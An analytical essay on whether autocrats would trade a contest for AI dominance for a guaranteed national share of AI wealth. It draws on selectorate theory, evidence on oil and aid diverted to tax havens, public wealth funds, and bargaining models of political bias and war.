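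Pensions give a ruler another way to protect himself. Knutsen and Rasmussen (2018) argue in *The Autocratic Welfare State* that pensions help a dictator make believable promises. A pension program commits him to paying people years ahead, which gives them a reason to want the regime to last. In their cross-country data, autocracies with pension programs were less likely to break down, though part of the reason may be that governments able to run a pension system are also harder to overthrow. The programs can also favor the groups whose loyalty matters most, such as soldiers and civil servants, in which case they are club goods rather than a share for the whole country.

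A ruler who fears a revolt or needs loyal officials has reason to pay people even if machines produce everything. But surveillance and AI security forces could weaken these motives too.

Fast growth under dictators is weaker evidence for the encompassing interest than it seems. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, so the economy was unlikely to have determined when they left. Growth rates changed noticeably after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. If the encompassing interest led every secure ruler to similar policies, replacing one with another would affect growth much less.

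Besley and Kudamatsu found in *Making Autocracy Work* that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. Their explanation is that leaders have to perform well when members of the selectorate can dismiss a bad leader without losing their own positions. This fits poorly with the idea that a ruler behaves best when he feels secure. It also suggests that a ruler's personal command over AI forces would be bad for growth, because nobody could dismiss him.

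### Output without shared incomes

If income from AI replaces taxes on labor, the ruler still wants the economy to produce as much as possible but no longer needs most people to have a part in it.

Suppose AI raises national income from $100 billion to $500 billion while people's earnings fall from $100 billion to $20 billion. A 50 percent tax on all income would then raise $250 billion instead of $50 billion, but only $10 billion of it would come from people's earnings. An epidemic that halved those earnings would reduce the ruler's revenue by 2 percent, whereas before AI it would have reduced it by half.

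He would still pay for the public goods that machines need, such as a reliable grid, ports and protection against cyberattacks, some of which would help everybody. But in the 2001 paper, McGuire also considers rulers who can supply public goods to one part of the economy and neglect the rest, and AI could make this much easier. Data centers and automated factories occupy a small part of a country, so a ruler could give them excellent power and security while letting the services everyone else uses decay.

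People and machines may also compete for the same resources. If the electricity used by a town supports $2 million of earnings a year, a 50 percent tax gives the ruler $1 million. If a data center would pay him $3 million for the same electricity, he gains by cutting off the town. Ruining taxpayers could therefore be profitable, whereas it was a mistake in McGuire and Olson's original model.

High taxes would also do him less harm. In the original model, the ruler limits taxes because people work less when he takes more, but machines don't need an incentive to work. Their owners still need an incentive to invest, unless the ruler or his allies own the machines. McGuire's 2015 paper includes a case in which taxes don't discourage anyone directly. The ruler then takes everything except the minimum he must leave people to keep them from removing him. That minimum depends on the danger they pose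 to him, so it falls if AI surveillance makes revolt harder.

For the same reason, the encompassing interest would lead a ruler to want a large guaranteed national share, but not to want his citizens to receive it. Sharing would still be cheap for him. In the example, people have $10 billion left after tax, compared with $50 billion before AI. He could restore their old incomes for $40 billion a year, or 16 percent of his revenue. He would get almost none of it back through higher output, but a moderate fear of unrest might be enough to make him pay.

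## What form a guaranteed national share takes, and who can capture it

Suppose the leading AI countries promised a country of 100 million people $50 billion a year if it stayed out of a contest for dominance. That is $500 a person each year, but individuals might not receive it. The money could go to the finance ministry, a national fund or people's bank accounts. The share could also be something other than money, such as stock in AI companies or time on their computers.

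Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the options for sharing AI's benefits between countries into three groups: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and a portion of the profits. They note that recipients may prefer money to other help of the same value because they can spend it on anything. For the same reason, money is the easiest form to divert, since a minister can send it to a Swiss bank but gains little from a medical chatbot that everyone can already use for free.

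| Form of the share | Who controls it at home | How a ruler could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the treasury | The government | Keep it or pay it to supporters |
| Stock in AI companies | Whoever votes the shares and decides when to sell | Put allies in charge of the fund |
| Computing power | Whoever hands out the hours | Reserve it for the security services, or rent it out for cash |
| Technology and services open to all | The users, unless the government blocks them | Cut public spending on whatever the services replace |
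| Dividends to persons | Whoever keeps the list of recipients, and then the recipients | Strike opponents off the list, tax the dividend or cut other benefits |

An allotment of computing power would probably benefit a government more than its citizens, even if the government was honest. Dennis and colleagues note that computing power is of little use without skilled people and data, and in a poor country the state and a few large companies may have most of both. They also suggest that cloud companies could catch dangerous training projects by monitoring how customers use computing power. The same monitoring might also reveal a surveillance program.

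Even when a service is open to all, some people may not be able to afford it or get online to use it. In January 2025, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access.

Dividends are the hardest form to steal outright, but a government can recover part of their value by cutting other benefits. If it already spends $200 a year per citizen on pensions and food subsidies, it can abolish these when the $500 dividend arrives and save $20 billion. Each citizen is then only $300 better off, even though every dividend is paid in full.

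### What a free benefit is worth to a leader

In the earlier example, a leader with a thousand supporters refused to buy a public good because it cost him more than his supporters thought it was worth. When foreigners pay for it, he no longer has that reason to refuse. Whether he gains from the good depends on what would happen to it if he lost power.

Let a be the value of the benefit to each person. In the selectorate model, a challenger's offer is worth R/S to each supporter, and the leader must match it with a payment of x. If the benefit arrives whoever governs, supporters get it whether they stay loyal or desert, so the leader must pay until

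x + a = R/S + a

The two a's cancel, so he pays R/S as before. Everyone is better off, but the benefit doesn't change his hold on power.

Now suppose the benefit would end if the leader fell. A deserter would lose it, so the leader only has to pay each supporter enough that x + a = R/S. He saves a on each supporter, or W × a in total, up to the amount he now pays them.

Take a country where all 100 million citizens belong to the selectorate, the government has revenue of $100 billion and the leader supplies only private goods. He then pays each supporter $1,000. A share worth $500 a head, or $50 billion in total, is worth the following to him:

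| What happens to the $50 billion | Gain to a leader with 1,000 supporters | Gain to a leader with 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens get it, whoever governs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Citizens get it only while he governs | $0.5 million | $20 billion |
| The treasury gets it, whoever governs | $49.9995 billion | $30 billion |
| The treasury gets it only while he governs | $50 billion | $50 billion |

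The third row applies the retention rate, 1 − W/S, to the new revenue. In the last row, the leader keeps everything because a challenger can't bid with money that would stop the day he took office.

Both leaders would rather the money went to the treasury than to a citizens' benefit that would end with their rule. Treasury revenue is worth about 100,000 times as much as the benefit to the leader with a thousand supporters, and one and a half times as much to the leader with forty million. These figures assume that anybody could replace a general, which is unrealistic, but the result holds without that assumption. If only 5,000 people could serve in the coalition of 1,000, the leader would keep $40 billion of the treasury revenue, and the citizens' benefit would still be worth $0.5 million to him.

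A benefit that people receive no matter who governs could slightly harm the leader. Suppose again that only 5,000 people could serve, and that supporters value money by its square root, as in the earlier example of a shrinking coalition. With a guaranteed $500 a year, a supporter who deserts no longer risks ending up with nothing, so the leader has to pay each supporter about $4.07 million instead of $4 million to keep them loyal. The real effect would be even smaller, because most members of a dictator's inner circle have savings.

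A much larger omission is that the model lets only the leader's own supporters remove him. If a dividend that depends on his staying in power reduces the chance of a successful revolt by one percentage point a year, it protects about $1 billion of his annual income, or 2,000 times what he saves on payments. But this works only if people believe the dividend would end with his rule. The foreign governments paying for it would have to threaten to cut off a whole population for overthrowing a dictator, and a challenger could reply that they would make the same deal with him.

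### Oil and aid money in offshore accounts

Oil revenue is a good guide to what happens when a government receives a large sum that it didn't raise from taxpayers. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues looked for the diverted part of this revenue in foreign banks. They used restricted data from the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that residents of each country held in 43 foreign financial centers between 1977 and 2010. They classed 17 of these centers, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, as havens because they specialize in secrecy and asset protection.

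A ruler who wants more money can pump more oil, so a link between oil income and hidden deposits might only reflect his plans. The researchers therefore used changes in the world oil price, which individual rulers mostly can't control. They compared oil-rich countries with oil-poor ones that had similar political regimes.

When the oil price doubled, haven deposits belonging to oil-rich autocracies rose by 22 percent, or almost 1.5 percent of GDP. The same price increase raised GDP in oil-rich countries by about 10 percent, so roughly 15 percent of the windfall ended up in haven accounts. Oil-rich countries that were not autocracies showed no such effect.

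The data don't identify the account holders, and some may have been ordinary businesspeople avoiding tax. Two further results make it more likely that the holders were rulers and their associates. Haven deposits from autocracies began to rise a few quarters before elections, particularly in countries with a lot of oil. And the researchers found no similar rise when prices went up for commodities that governments usually don't control, such as wool and rice, although private exporters would have had more to hide.

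The 15 percent is not an estimate of what a ruler keeps. It excludes accounts held through shell companies in other havens, anything he spent at home on palaces or soldiers, and securities, which make up much of the wealth in havens. But some of the deposits it counts probably belonged to his supporters. We also can't assume that the other 85 percent reached the public.

Foreign aid is closer to a guaranteed share in one respect, because the donor can watch how the government spends it. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) applied a similar method to the 22 countries most dependent on World Bank aid, each of which received aid worth more than 2 percent of its GDP a year. In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1 percent of GDP, its deposits in tax havens rose by 3.4 percent. These deposits averaged 2.2 percent of GDP, so the increase was about 0.075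 percent of GDP, or 7.5 percent of the aid. Deposits in other financial centers, such as Germany and France, did not rise.

A war or an earthquake can bring in aid and drive out private money, so the researchers repeated the test without such periods. They also ran it using only the aid that earlier commitments predicted. The result held both times. Deposits rose less when local firms did more of the work, which is evidence against the explanation that local contractors were sending their fees abroad. The diverted money need not have been the aid itself. If the World Bank pays for a road that the government had planned to build anyway, officials can steal what they had set aside for it.

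The 7.5 percent is half the figure for oil. Andersen and colleagues suggest that monitoring by donors explains the gap, which is plausible, although the two studies cover different countries. But their other estimates show more leakage where aid was a larger share of GDP. Across the 46 countries where aid exceeded 1 percent of GDP, about 4 percent leaked, too little to distinguish from zero. In the seven countries where it exceeded 3 percent, about 15 percent leaked, as much as for oil despite the monitoring.

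A generous AI share would probably make a poor country more dependent than any of those seven. In the example, it equals half of the government's revenue. Large payments may not have caused the higher leakage, since the countries that receive the most aid also tend to be the worst governed. But these are also the countries where a share would do the most good. International agreements on bank transparency may not reduce leakage much. The leakage estimates were similar before and after 2009, when havens came under pressure to exchange information with other governments, though they are imprecise for such short periods.

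### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Norway has put its oil revenue into a national fund since the 1990s. The fund is now worth well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. The central bank manages the money under rules approved by parliament, and the government spends roughly the expected return, about 3 percent a year, through the ordinary budget rather than sending citizens checks. In the terms of the table above, this is a payment to the treasury, the form a ruler can capture most easily.

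Norway's oil fund works because voters, auditors and newspapers can see what happens to the money. They could already scrutinize public spending before the country found oil. Without such scrutiny, a fund does not protect the public's share. According to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates diverted more than $4.5 billion from Malaysia's state fund 1MDB. Najib Razak, then prime minister, chaired its advisory board, and Malaysian courts later convicted him of corruption.

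A 1976 amendment to Alaska's constitution set up a fund for part of the state's oil income, and since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend directly to almost every resident. The dividend is very popular, and in a 1999 advisory vote 83 percent of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. Yet the constitution protects only the fund's principal. When the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, so residents received $1,022 instead of more than $2,000. The state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could decide the amount each year. The next governor won office promising full dividends, but the legislature didn't pay them.

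The money Alaskans lost stayed with the state and didn't go to the governor's friends, so the cut was not theft. But it happened in a democracy, to a program that had run for more than thirty years and paid most voters. A dictator could cut a new program much more easily.

The Gulf monarchies are harder to reconcile with selectorate theory. Oil and gas rents averaged half of Kuwait's GDP over the period of the oil study, and the ruling family chooses the government. Yet citizens get free health care, free schooling and cheap electricity, and most get a government job. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic food for more than a year. Within weeks, Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion of new spending, including housing and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry.

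If W is only a few hundred princes and officials, W × a is far too small to explain this generosity. The timing of the 2011 payments suggests that the rulers feared a revolt, as Eibl and Hertog argued for Oman.

Having few citizens also helps the smaller monarchies. A ruler with $50 billion and one million citizens can give each of them $20,000 and keep $30 billion, whereas the same gift to 100 million citizens would cost $2 trillion. Foreigners are the majority in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they receive much less. The benefits are therefore club goods, and a government can revoke membership. Since 2024, Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship. Many had acquired it through marriage, so this was not mainly a purge of dissidents, but it showed everyone else how easily the state can end a person's claim to benefits.

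A ruler with a small coalition may share a great deal when he has plenty of money and reason to fear his citizens, but he still chooses how much to share and who qualifies. Kuwait's elected parliament could press for more until the emir suspended it in 2024.

### Offers from one country to another

A guaranteed national share would come from abroad, as part of a bargain. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the United States could offer other countries in return for following safety rules or leaving the most advanced AI development to an American-led project. These offers could include money, monitored access to advanced models, military protection and a say in decisions about new systems.

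Justen calls an offer benefit-sharing if it makes the recipient better off without giving it much more power relative to the provider. Power-sharing changes that balance, for example by handing over the weights of a leading model, supplying offensive weapons or granting a veto over how the most advanced AI is used. The distinction isn't sharp, because a very large payment that the provider can't take back also gives the recipient power. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China might give up its program and then find that the United States kept the technology and stopped paying.

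This distinction is about power between countries, but a payment can also change who has power within one. Justen mentions that money could go either to governments or directly to their citizens. Paying the government would increase the revenue of the ruler in the example by half, and he could spend the extra money on police and surveillance. Paying citizens directly would give the money to people who might want to remove him from power.

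The conditions under which the provider would stop the share also matter. A provider can cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time, but it can't take back weights or cash it has already handed over. If the share stops only when the country breaks the agreement, a challenger can promise to honor it, so the incumbent gains no advantage over him. If the share stops when a particular ruler falls, the provider has in effect taken his side. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries might use the threat of withdrawal to coerce weaker ones. Losing a share could also leave a country that had budgeted around it worse off than if it had never had one.

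Some kinds of sharing could make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between countries and so encourages the one behind to compete. Sharing money narrows the gap less directly, although a government can use it to buy chips. Justen adds that a country might speed up its AI program just to get a better deal for stopping it.

Dennis and colleagues see problems with both ways of distributing the money inside a country. Paying people directly means that outsiders decide how to distribute a large part of the country's income, while paying through the government invites political interference. The objection to outsiders is serious, since a democracy may have good reasons to spend a share on hospitals instead of checks. But a ruler who wants to keep the money can make the same objection, and foreign negotiators may not be able to tell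 which governments are sincere.

They would also have to find someone willing to pay. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above an enormous threshold. Governments could instead tax the companies and increase foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

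### Public wealth funds for AI

The more detailed plans are domestic. In April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper that called for a public wealth fund in the United States, among other reforms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, The Decoder reports. AI companies would supply part of the initial money, and citizens would receive the returns directly, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul*.

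Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more radical bill in June. It would require leading AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue to hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* values the resulting fund at about $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5 percent a year, or more than $1,000 for each American.

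That is $350 billion a year. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, or about $261 billion a year at that rate. The companies that make the models have made little or no profit so far, so the fund would probably have to sell some of its shares to pay the dividend, and the payments would depend on investors staying optimistic about AI.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, when companies first adopt AI, a monopolist's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces. A tax on those profits can't fully compensate the workers until AI becomes more productive. To compensate them fully before then, the government would also have to tax people whose wages AI has raised, such as the engineers who build it.

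Stock carries votes as well as income. Under the Sanders bill, citizens would get the dividends, while a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the voting shares and could use them to block decisions it considered bad for the country. A president whose party controlled the Senate might fill the commission with loyalists and gain great influence over every leading AI company. Someone who wanted control of AI more than money could therefore support such a fund even if all its income went to the public. Norway limits this danger by barring its fund from owning more than 10 percent of any listed company.

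President Trump said in June 2026 that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", Prospect reports. His administration already had stakes in Intel and several other companies. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

The American plans rely on taxing or persuading companies that are mostly based in the United States. A country without such companies can copy the fund's design, but it has nothing comparable to put into it. Its citizens would need a share of foreign companies' profits, and neither the Sanders bill nor OpenAI's fund would pay dividends to foreigners.

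### Getting a ruler to agree

If dividends go straight to citizens, independent inspectors check that they arrive, and payments continue no matter who governs, a ruler can steal very little but also has very little reason to sign the agreement.

An elected leader would feel much more pressure to accept. Suppose the incumbent rejects the $500 dividend and a challenger promises to accept it. The challenger's offer is worth R/S + a to each supporter, so to stay in power the incumbent must pay each of his own supporters an extra $500, or W × a in total. That comes to $20 billion for a leader with forty million supporters, but only $0.5 million for one with a thousand. For the second leader, almost any drawback to accepting would outweigh that sum. He might worry that opponents would spend their dividends on organising against him, or he might not want foreign inspectors in the country.

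The negotiators could buy his consent by sending part of the share to the treasury. Suppose he wants at least $10 billion a year for himself and keeps 80 percent of new revenue because his supporters are fairly hard to replace. The treasury would then have to receive $12.5 billion, leaving $37.5 billion for citizens, or $375 each. Many people in the paying countries would call this a bribe to a dictator, and it would be one, but without it his citizens might get nothing.

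The treasury payment would also give the provider some leverage. If the ruler started taxing the dividends or striking opponents off the list, the provider could suspend the treasury payment, which would cost him $10 billion a year. Suspending the dividends would hurt his citizens but hardly affect him, unless he feared that they would revolt.

The threat works only if the provider discovers the theft quickly. With monthly payments, a ruler who seized one month's dividends would take about $3.1 billion and keep $2.5 billion after paying his supporters, which isn't worth losing $10 billion every year. If inspectors took a year to notice, he could keep $30 billion, as much as he would get from the treasury payment in three years. To catch him within a month, they would need regular access to the list of recipients, the banks and the government's accounts. A ruler who pays his supporters in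 secret has good reason to refuse that access, even if he never intended to touch the dividends.

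## Comparing the payoffs from dominance and from a guaranteed share

A payment to the treasury can buy a ruler's consent to a guaranteed share, but only if he values it more than a contest for AI dominance. The argument that rulers with small coalitions will choose the contest has four premises, the last of which should follow from the others:

1. Leaders want to stay in power.
2. A leader who depends on few people keeps their support most cheaply with private goods.
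3. AI dominance would bring a leader more private goods than a guaranteed national share would.
4. Leaders with small coalitions therefore value the share less, relative to dominance, than leaders with large coalitions do.

The assumption that leaders want to stay in power is fairly safe, although some also want glory or revenge. The evidence that leaders who need few supporters rely more on private goods is mixed. In Bausch's laboratory study, such leaders did pay their supporters privately, but across countries the link between coalition size and corruption disappeared when Clarke and Stone corrected the original tests. Arena and Nicoletti also argue that a leader with a large coalition may prefer club goods for his own side, which would make elected leaders less different from leaders who need few supporters. Nobody has direct evidence on the private goods that AI dominance would bring,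 because no country has achieved it.

Selectorate theory doesn't supply the missing premise. Suppose dominance would bring the treasury D a year and the ruler has a chance p of achieving it, while a guaranteed share would pay the treasury T for certain. If he cares only about the money he can keep on average, he compares

p × (1 − W/S) × D with (1 − W/S) × T

The retention rate multiplies both sides, so it cancels. A leader with a coalition of any size should accept the share whenever T is at least p × D. For example, an even chance of $100 billion and a certain $50 billion are each worth $40 billion to a ruler who keeps 80 percent and $30 billion to a leader who keeps 60 percent.

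Coalition size matters once the $50 billion goes to citizens as dividends. As in the earlier example, refusing costs the leader with a thousand supporters only $0.5 million, but it costs the leader with forty million supporters $20 billion. In the model even she would refuse, because the gamble is worth $30 billion to her. But that assumes she can keep 60 percent of the proceeds, which no real democracy would allow.

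So a small coalition isn't enough for the argument to hold. Either the share must reach citizens without passing through the ruler, or dominance must offer him something money can't replace.

### A coalition member's gamble

Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) argues that a very large expansion of resources would make countries less willing to fight over them, because people who are already far richer gain little from a larger share. Suppose AI multiplies the combined income of two equal countries by 1,000. An even split gives all citizens 1,000 times their present income, while a country that wins 90 percent of the total can give its citizens 1,800 times. If losing would leave a citizen with his present income and he values every doubling of income equally (logarithmic utility), he should prefer the even split unless his country's chance of winning is above 92 percent.

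A member of the winning coalition could do far better than a citizen after a victory. Let his holdings then be k times a citizen's, and suppose that he starts from a citizen's income and that the guaranteed share brings him no private bonus. The lowest chance of winning at which he would gamble is

ln 1,000 / ln(1,800 × k)

The table also gives the result if he values money by its square root, as in the earlier example of a shrinking coalition.

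| Member's holdings after a win, as a multiple of a citizen's | Chance he needs, logarithmic utility | Chance he needs, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 74% |
| 10 | 71% | 23% |
| 100 | 57% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 2% |

A ruler with a small coalition can easily provide a large k. Giving each of a thousand supporters a thousand times a citizen's portion takes a million portions, or 1 percent of the winnings in a country of 100 million. A leader with forty million supporters in the same country could give each of them at most 2.5 times the average, even if everyone else got nothing, and each supporter would still need an 82 percent chance of winning. This is the strongest argument for the view that small coalitions make dominance more attractive.

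But by the same arithmetic, a small part of the guaranteed share is enough to win supporters over to it. If a coalition member can also capture a thousand times a citizen's portion of that share, he needs a 96 percent chance of winning before he will gamble, which is more than a citizen needs. Diminishing returns apply to spoils too, and he would be risking a millionfold gain to get a 1.8-millionfold one. For a coalition of a thousand, these larger portions again take only 1 percent of the share.

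Members who are already rich are harder to satisfy with an ordinary dividend. Suppose a member has 100 times a citizen's income today and would keep that advantage after a win. A citizen's dividend would multiply his income by only 11, but a win would multiply it by 1,800, so he would gamble if his chance of winning were above 32 percent. If his present businesses would grow with the economy under the guaranteed share, that threshold returns to 92 percent.

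A coalition member also has to consider whether the ruler will still need him after winning. If nine in ten members expect to end up as ordinary citizens of the victorious country, the threshold for k = 1,000 rises from 48 to 84 percent.

These percentages depend heavily on how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises. With square-root utility, a member who expects a thousandfold bonus would gamble on a 2 percent chance of winning. If an income of x times today's were worth 1 − 1/x, so that 1,000 times his present income gave him almost everything money could, he would need at least a 99.9 percent chance, whatever his bonus. Drexler notes that most people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall, which suggests that the true thresholds are higher than the logarithmic ones. The safe conclusion is that a private bonus for winning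 makes the gamble more attractive, and that a similar bonus for accepting the share largely offsets this effect.

### If power is the prize

Drexler concedes that the value people place on "power over others remains problematic" for his argument. Suppose a ruler cares only about his country's fraction of the two countries' total power. The even split gives him 50 percent, a win gives him 90 percent, and a loss leaves him with almost nothing. He should gamble if his chance of winning is above 50/90, or 56 percent. Multiplying everyone's resources, even by a million, doesn't change this threshold. His rival can't compensate him with money either, unless the ruler can use it to gain power at the rival's expense.

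Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, show how the pursuit of power can lead to war even when each country acts as a single decision-maker. They distinguish military power, which determines who would win a war, from political power, which determines who gets what in peacetime. If a country has a 70 percent chance of winning everything but gets only 50 percent in peace, it gains by attacking whenever its losses from fighting would be less than 20 percent of the total. Their one-period model assumes these losses are equally likely to take any value from zero to the whole total, so the probability of war equals the 20-point gap between military and political power.

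A guaranteed share is a peacetime allocation in this sense. If negotiators fix it at half and AI later raises one country's odds of winning a war to 70 percent, that country has a reason to abandon the agreement. Countries would therefore need to renegotiate the share regularly or find a way to keep the odds from shifting. Herrera and colleagues also find that concern for the future can make countries more willing to fight, because a victory brings political and military power they can use later. The two sides can agree on how to divide this year's resources, but not, in advance, on how the winner of an indecisive war would use its new power.

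This is a problem for both the argument about small coalitions and the guaranteed share. If countries fight because their chance of winning has grown larger than their share, an elected government may fight too.

### If losing costs office or life

The gamble looks worse if defeat would leave a coalition member poorer than he started, say with a thousandth of his present income. With logarithmic utility, a member who expects a thousandfold bonus for winning now needs a 65 percent chance of victory, up from 48, and one who expects a tenfold bonus needs 83 percent, up from 71. As his income after a defeat approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100 percent. Many rulers risked their lives to take power, so this calculation makes them look too cautious, but it suggests that a ruler who expects to survive failure will take chances that others won't.

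Whether a leader stays in office after losing a war depends on the leader's coalition. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, argue that democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lose office after a defeat. Democratic leaders therefore start only wars they expect to win, and put more resources into winning them.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, add that an autocrat's position changes over time. A new autocrat doesn't yet know which of his supporters he likes or trusts. As he finds out, he replaces the ones he dislikes, and those who remain become more confident of keeping their payments. They are then less likely to abandon him after a defeat. In the model, a leader starts a dispute if his private value for it is at least

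(value of office) × (chance of survival without the dispute − chance of survival with it)

If a dispute would reduce a leader's chance of staying in office from 95 to 90 percent, it has to be worth at least 5 percent of the value of office for him to start it. If it would reduce the chance from 70 to 40 percent, it has to be worth at least 30 percent. A leader who is almost certain to fall might improve his chances by taking a risk, and would then start a dispute even if he disliked it. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

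Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested the model on 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New autocratic and democratic leaders started disputes at similar rates. Autocrats became more likely to start them the longer they stayed in office, while democratic leaders became less likely to. The difference was clear for starting disputes but much weaker for being targeted, which makes sense because leaders have more control over whether they start a dispute than over whether they are targeted in one.

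Applied to AI, this means that long-established rulers, rather than all rulers with small coalitions, are the most likely to join a contest for dominance. The model also implies that they would put less effort into winning, because the longer an autocrat rules, the more he gains politically by spending on his supporters instead of on the dispute. The study doesn't test the prediction about effort, but it matters here because a contest for AI dominance would require enormous investment in chips and power stations before it produced any spoils.

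### Political bias

A ruler's willingness to take risks also depends on who bears the losses. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli 2007) defines a decision-maker's political bias as his share of the gains from a conflict divided by his share of what is at risk. If a ruler controls 10 percent of his country's wealth and would take 30 percent of the spoils of war, his bias is 3. A ruler with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country as a whole would.

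In their model, a leader wants war if

B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own country's wealth)

Here p is his chance of winning, C is the fraction of its wealth that each country loses by fighting, and G is the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes. The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected loss.

Suppose two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each of them 10 percent of its wealth, and the winner takes 20 percent of the loser's, so C/G is one half. On average, a country that goes to war gains 10 in spoils and loses 20 from fighting and possible defeat. The ruler with a bias of 3 gets 30 percent of the spoils, or 3, and bears 10 percent of the losses, or 2, so he wants a war that would, on average, make his country poorer.

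With equal wealth and even odds, the condition reduces to

B > 1 + 2C/G

With C/G at one half, a leader therefore wants war only if his bias exceeds 2.

The ruler to worry about is one who would keep a much larger share of new gains than he has of existing wealth. Suppose a government taxes a quarter of national income and the ruler keeps 80 percent of the revenue, which gives him 20 percent of national income. If the spoils of dominance would go straight to the treasury, he would keep 80 percent of them, so his bias is 4. Greed alone doesn't create this bias, because a ruler who already owns 80 percent of the country and would keep 80 percent of the spoils has a bias of 1 and is as cautious about war as an average citizen.

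Winning reduces a ruler's bias because his spoils become wealth he could lose in the next war. After one victory, the ruler in the example would own 13.6 percent of a larger country instead of 10 percent, and his bias would fall from 3 to 2.2. Jackson and Morelli conclude that a country that keeps winning eventually stops fighting, because it has too much to lose and too little to gain from small neighbors.

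Elected leaders can also be biased. A war may help a president win re-election or benefit companies owned by his friends, whereas a leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1. Voters might choose a biased leader on purpose. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 gets its rival to pay 10 percent of its wealth without a war, as long as the rival's leader is unbiased. If both countries elect leaders with a bias of 3, they fight. Citizens who want a larger national share might therefore vote for a politician who seems eager for AI dominance, even though they don't want a race.

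### Paying a biased leader to stay out

In the example, the leader with a bias of 3 expects to gain 1 from a war. Jackson and Morelli assume that he would take the same 30 percent of a peaceful payment as of the spoils, so a payment of 3.33 would satisfy him. Whether he gets it depends on the other leader's bias.

| Rival leader's bias | Most the rival would pay | Least the biased leader would accept | Result |
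|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | Peace |
| 1.5 | 5 | 3.33 | Peace |
| 1.9 | 1 | 3.33 | War |

None of these rivals would start a war, since each has a bias below 2. But a leader with a bias of 1.9 has almost as much to gain as to lose from one, so he will pay very little to prevent it. The same result comes from the general condition for a payment to avoid war. With equal wealth and even odds, it is

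C/G ≥ (B₁ × B₂ − 1) / [2 × (1 + B₂)]

where B₂ is the bias of the leader who wants war and B₁ that of the rival. With B₂ at 3, the right side is 0.44 for a rival with a bias of 1.5 and 0.59 for one with a bias of 1.9. C/G is 0.5, so only the first rival can buy peace. The dividing line is a bias of about 1.67.

In this example, an unbiased rival could buy off any leader, however biased. If both leaders are unbiased, a suitable payment always exists, whatever the odds of winning and the costs of war, because war destroys wealth they could have divided. A small coalition on one side therefore doesn't rule out an agreement. The most dangerous combination is two leaders who would both profit personally from conflict.

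These results assume that the ruler keeps the same fraction of a payment as he would of spoils, which may not be true of a guaranteed share. If he took only 10 percent of the payment, in line with his share of the country's wealth, the rival would have to pay 10 instead of 3.33. Only an unbiased rival would pay that much, and he would gain nothing from the deal. If the payment went to 100 million citizens in equal dividends that the ruler couldn't tax, no realistic sum would satisfy the ruler.

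The leader must also keep his word after he has been paid. If he can't commit to that, a larger payment may be worse than a smaller one, because it makes him stronger. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which two countries each have a wealth of 100 and the weaker party in the negotiation is willing to pay up to 10. If it paid 10, the other country's chance of winning a war would rise to three quarters, and that country would attack anyway. If it paid 8, the odds would be almost even and the other country would keep the peace. A share of computing power could have the same effect, because the recipient could use it to train the AI systems it had promised not to build.

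### Why private goods can make a settlement easier

A settlement can include private goods for the people who have to approve it. Krainin and Ramsay (2018), in *Dyadic Conflict*, model two countries that divide both public goods, such as a secure border, and private goods, such as oil income. A member of a ruling elite with m members values a settlement at

x + y/m

where x is the public goods his country receives and y the private goods, which the elite divides equally. Ordinary citizens receive only x. In a democracy the typical voter decides and ignores the private goods.

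One country makes an offer without knowing whether the other is strong or weak. It can make a generous offer that either type would accept, or a lower one that a strong opponent would answer with war. Whether more private goods favor the generous or the lower offer depends on who rules.

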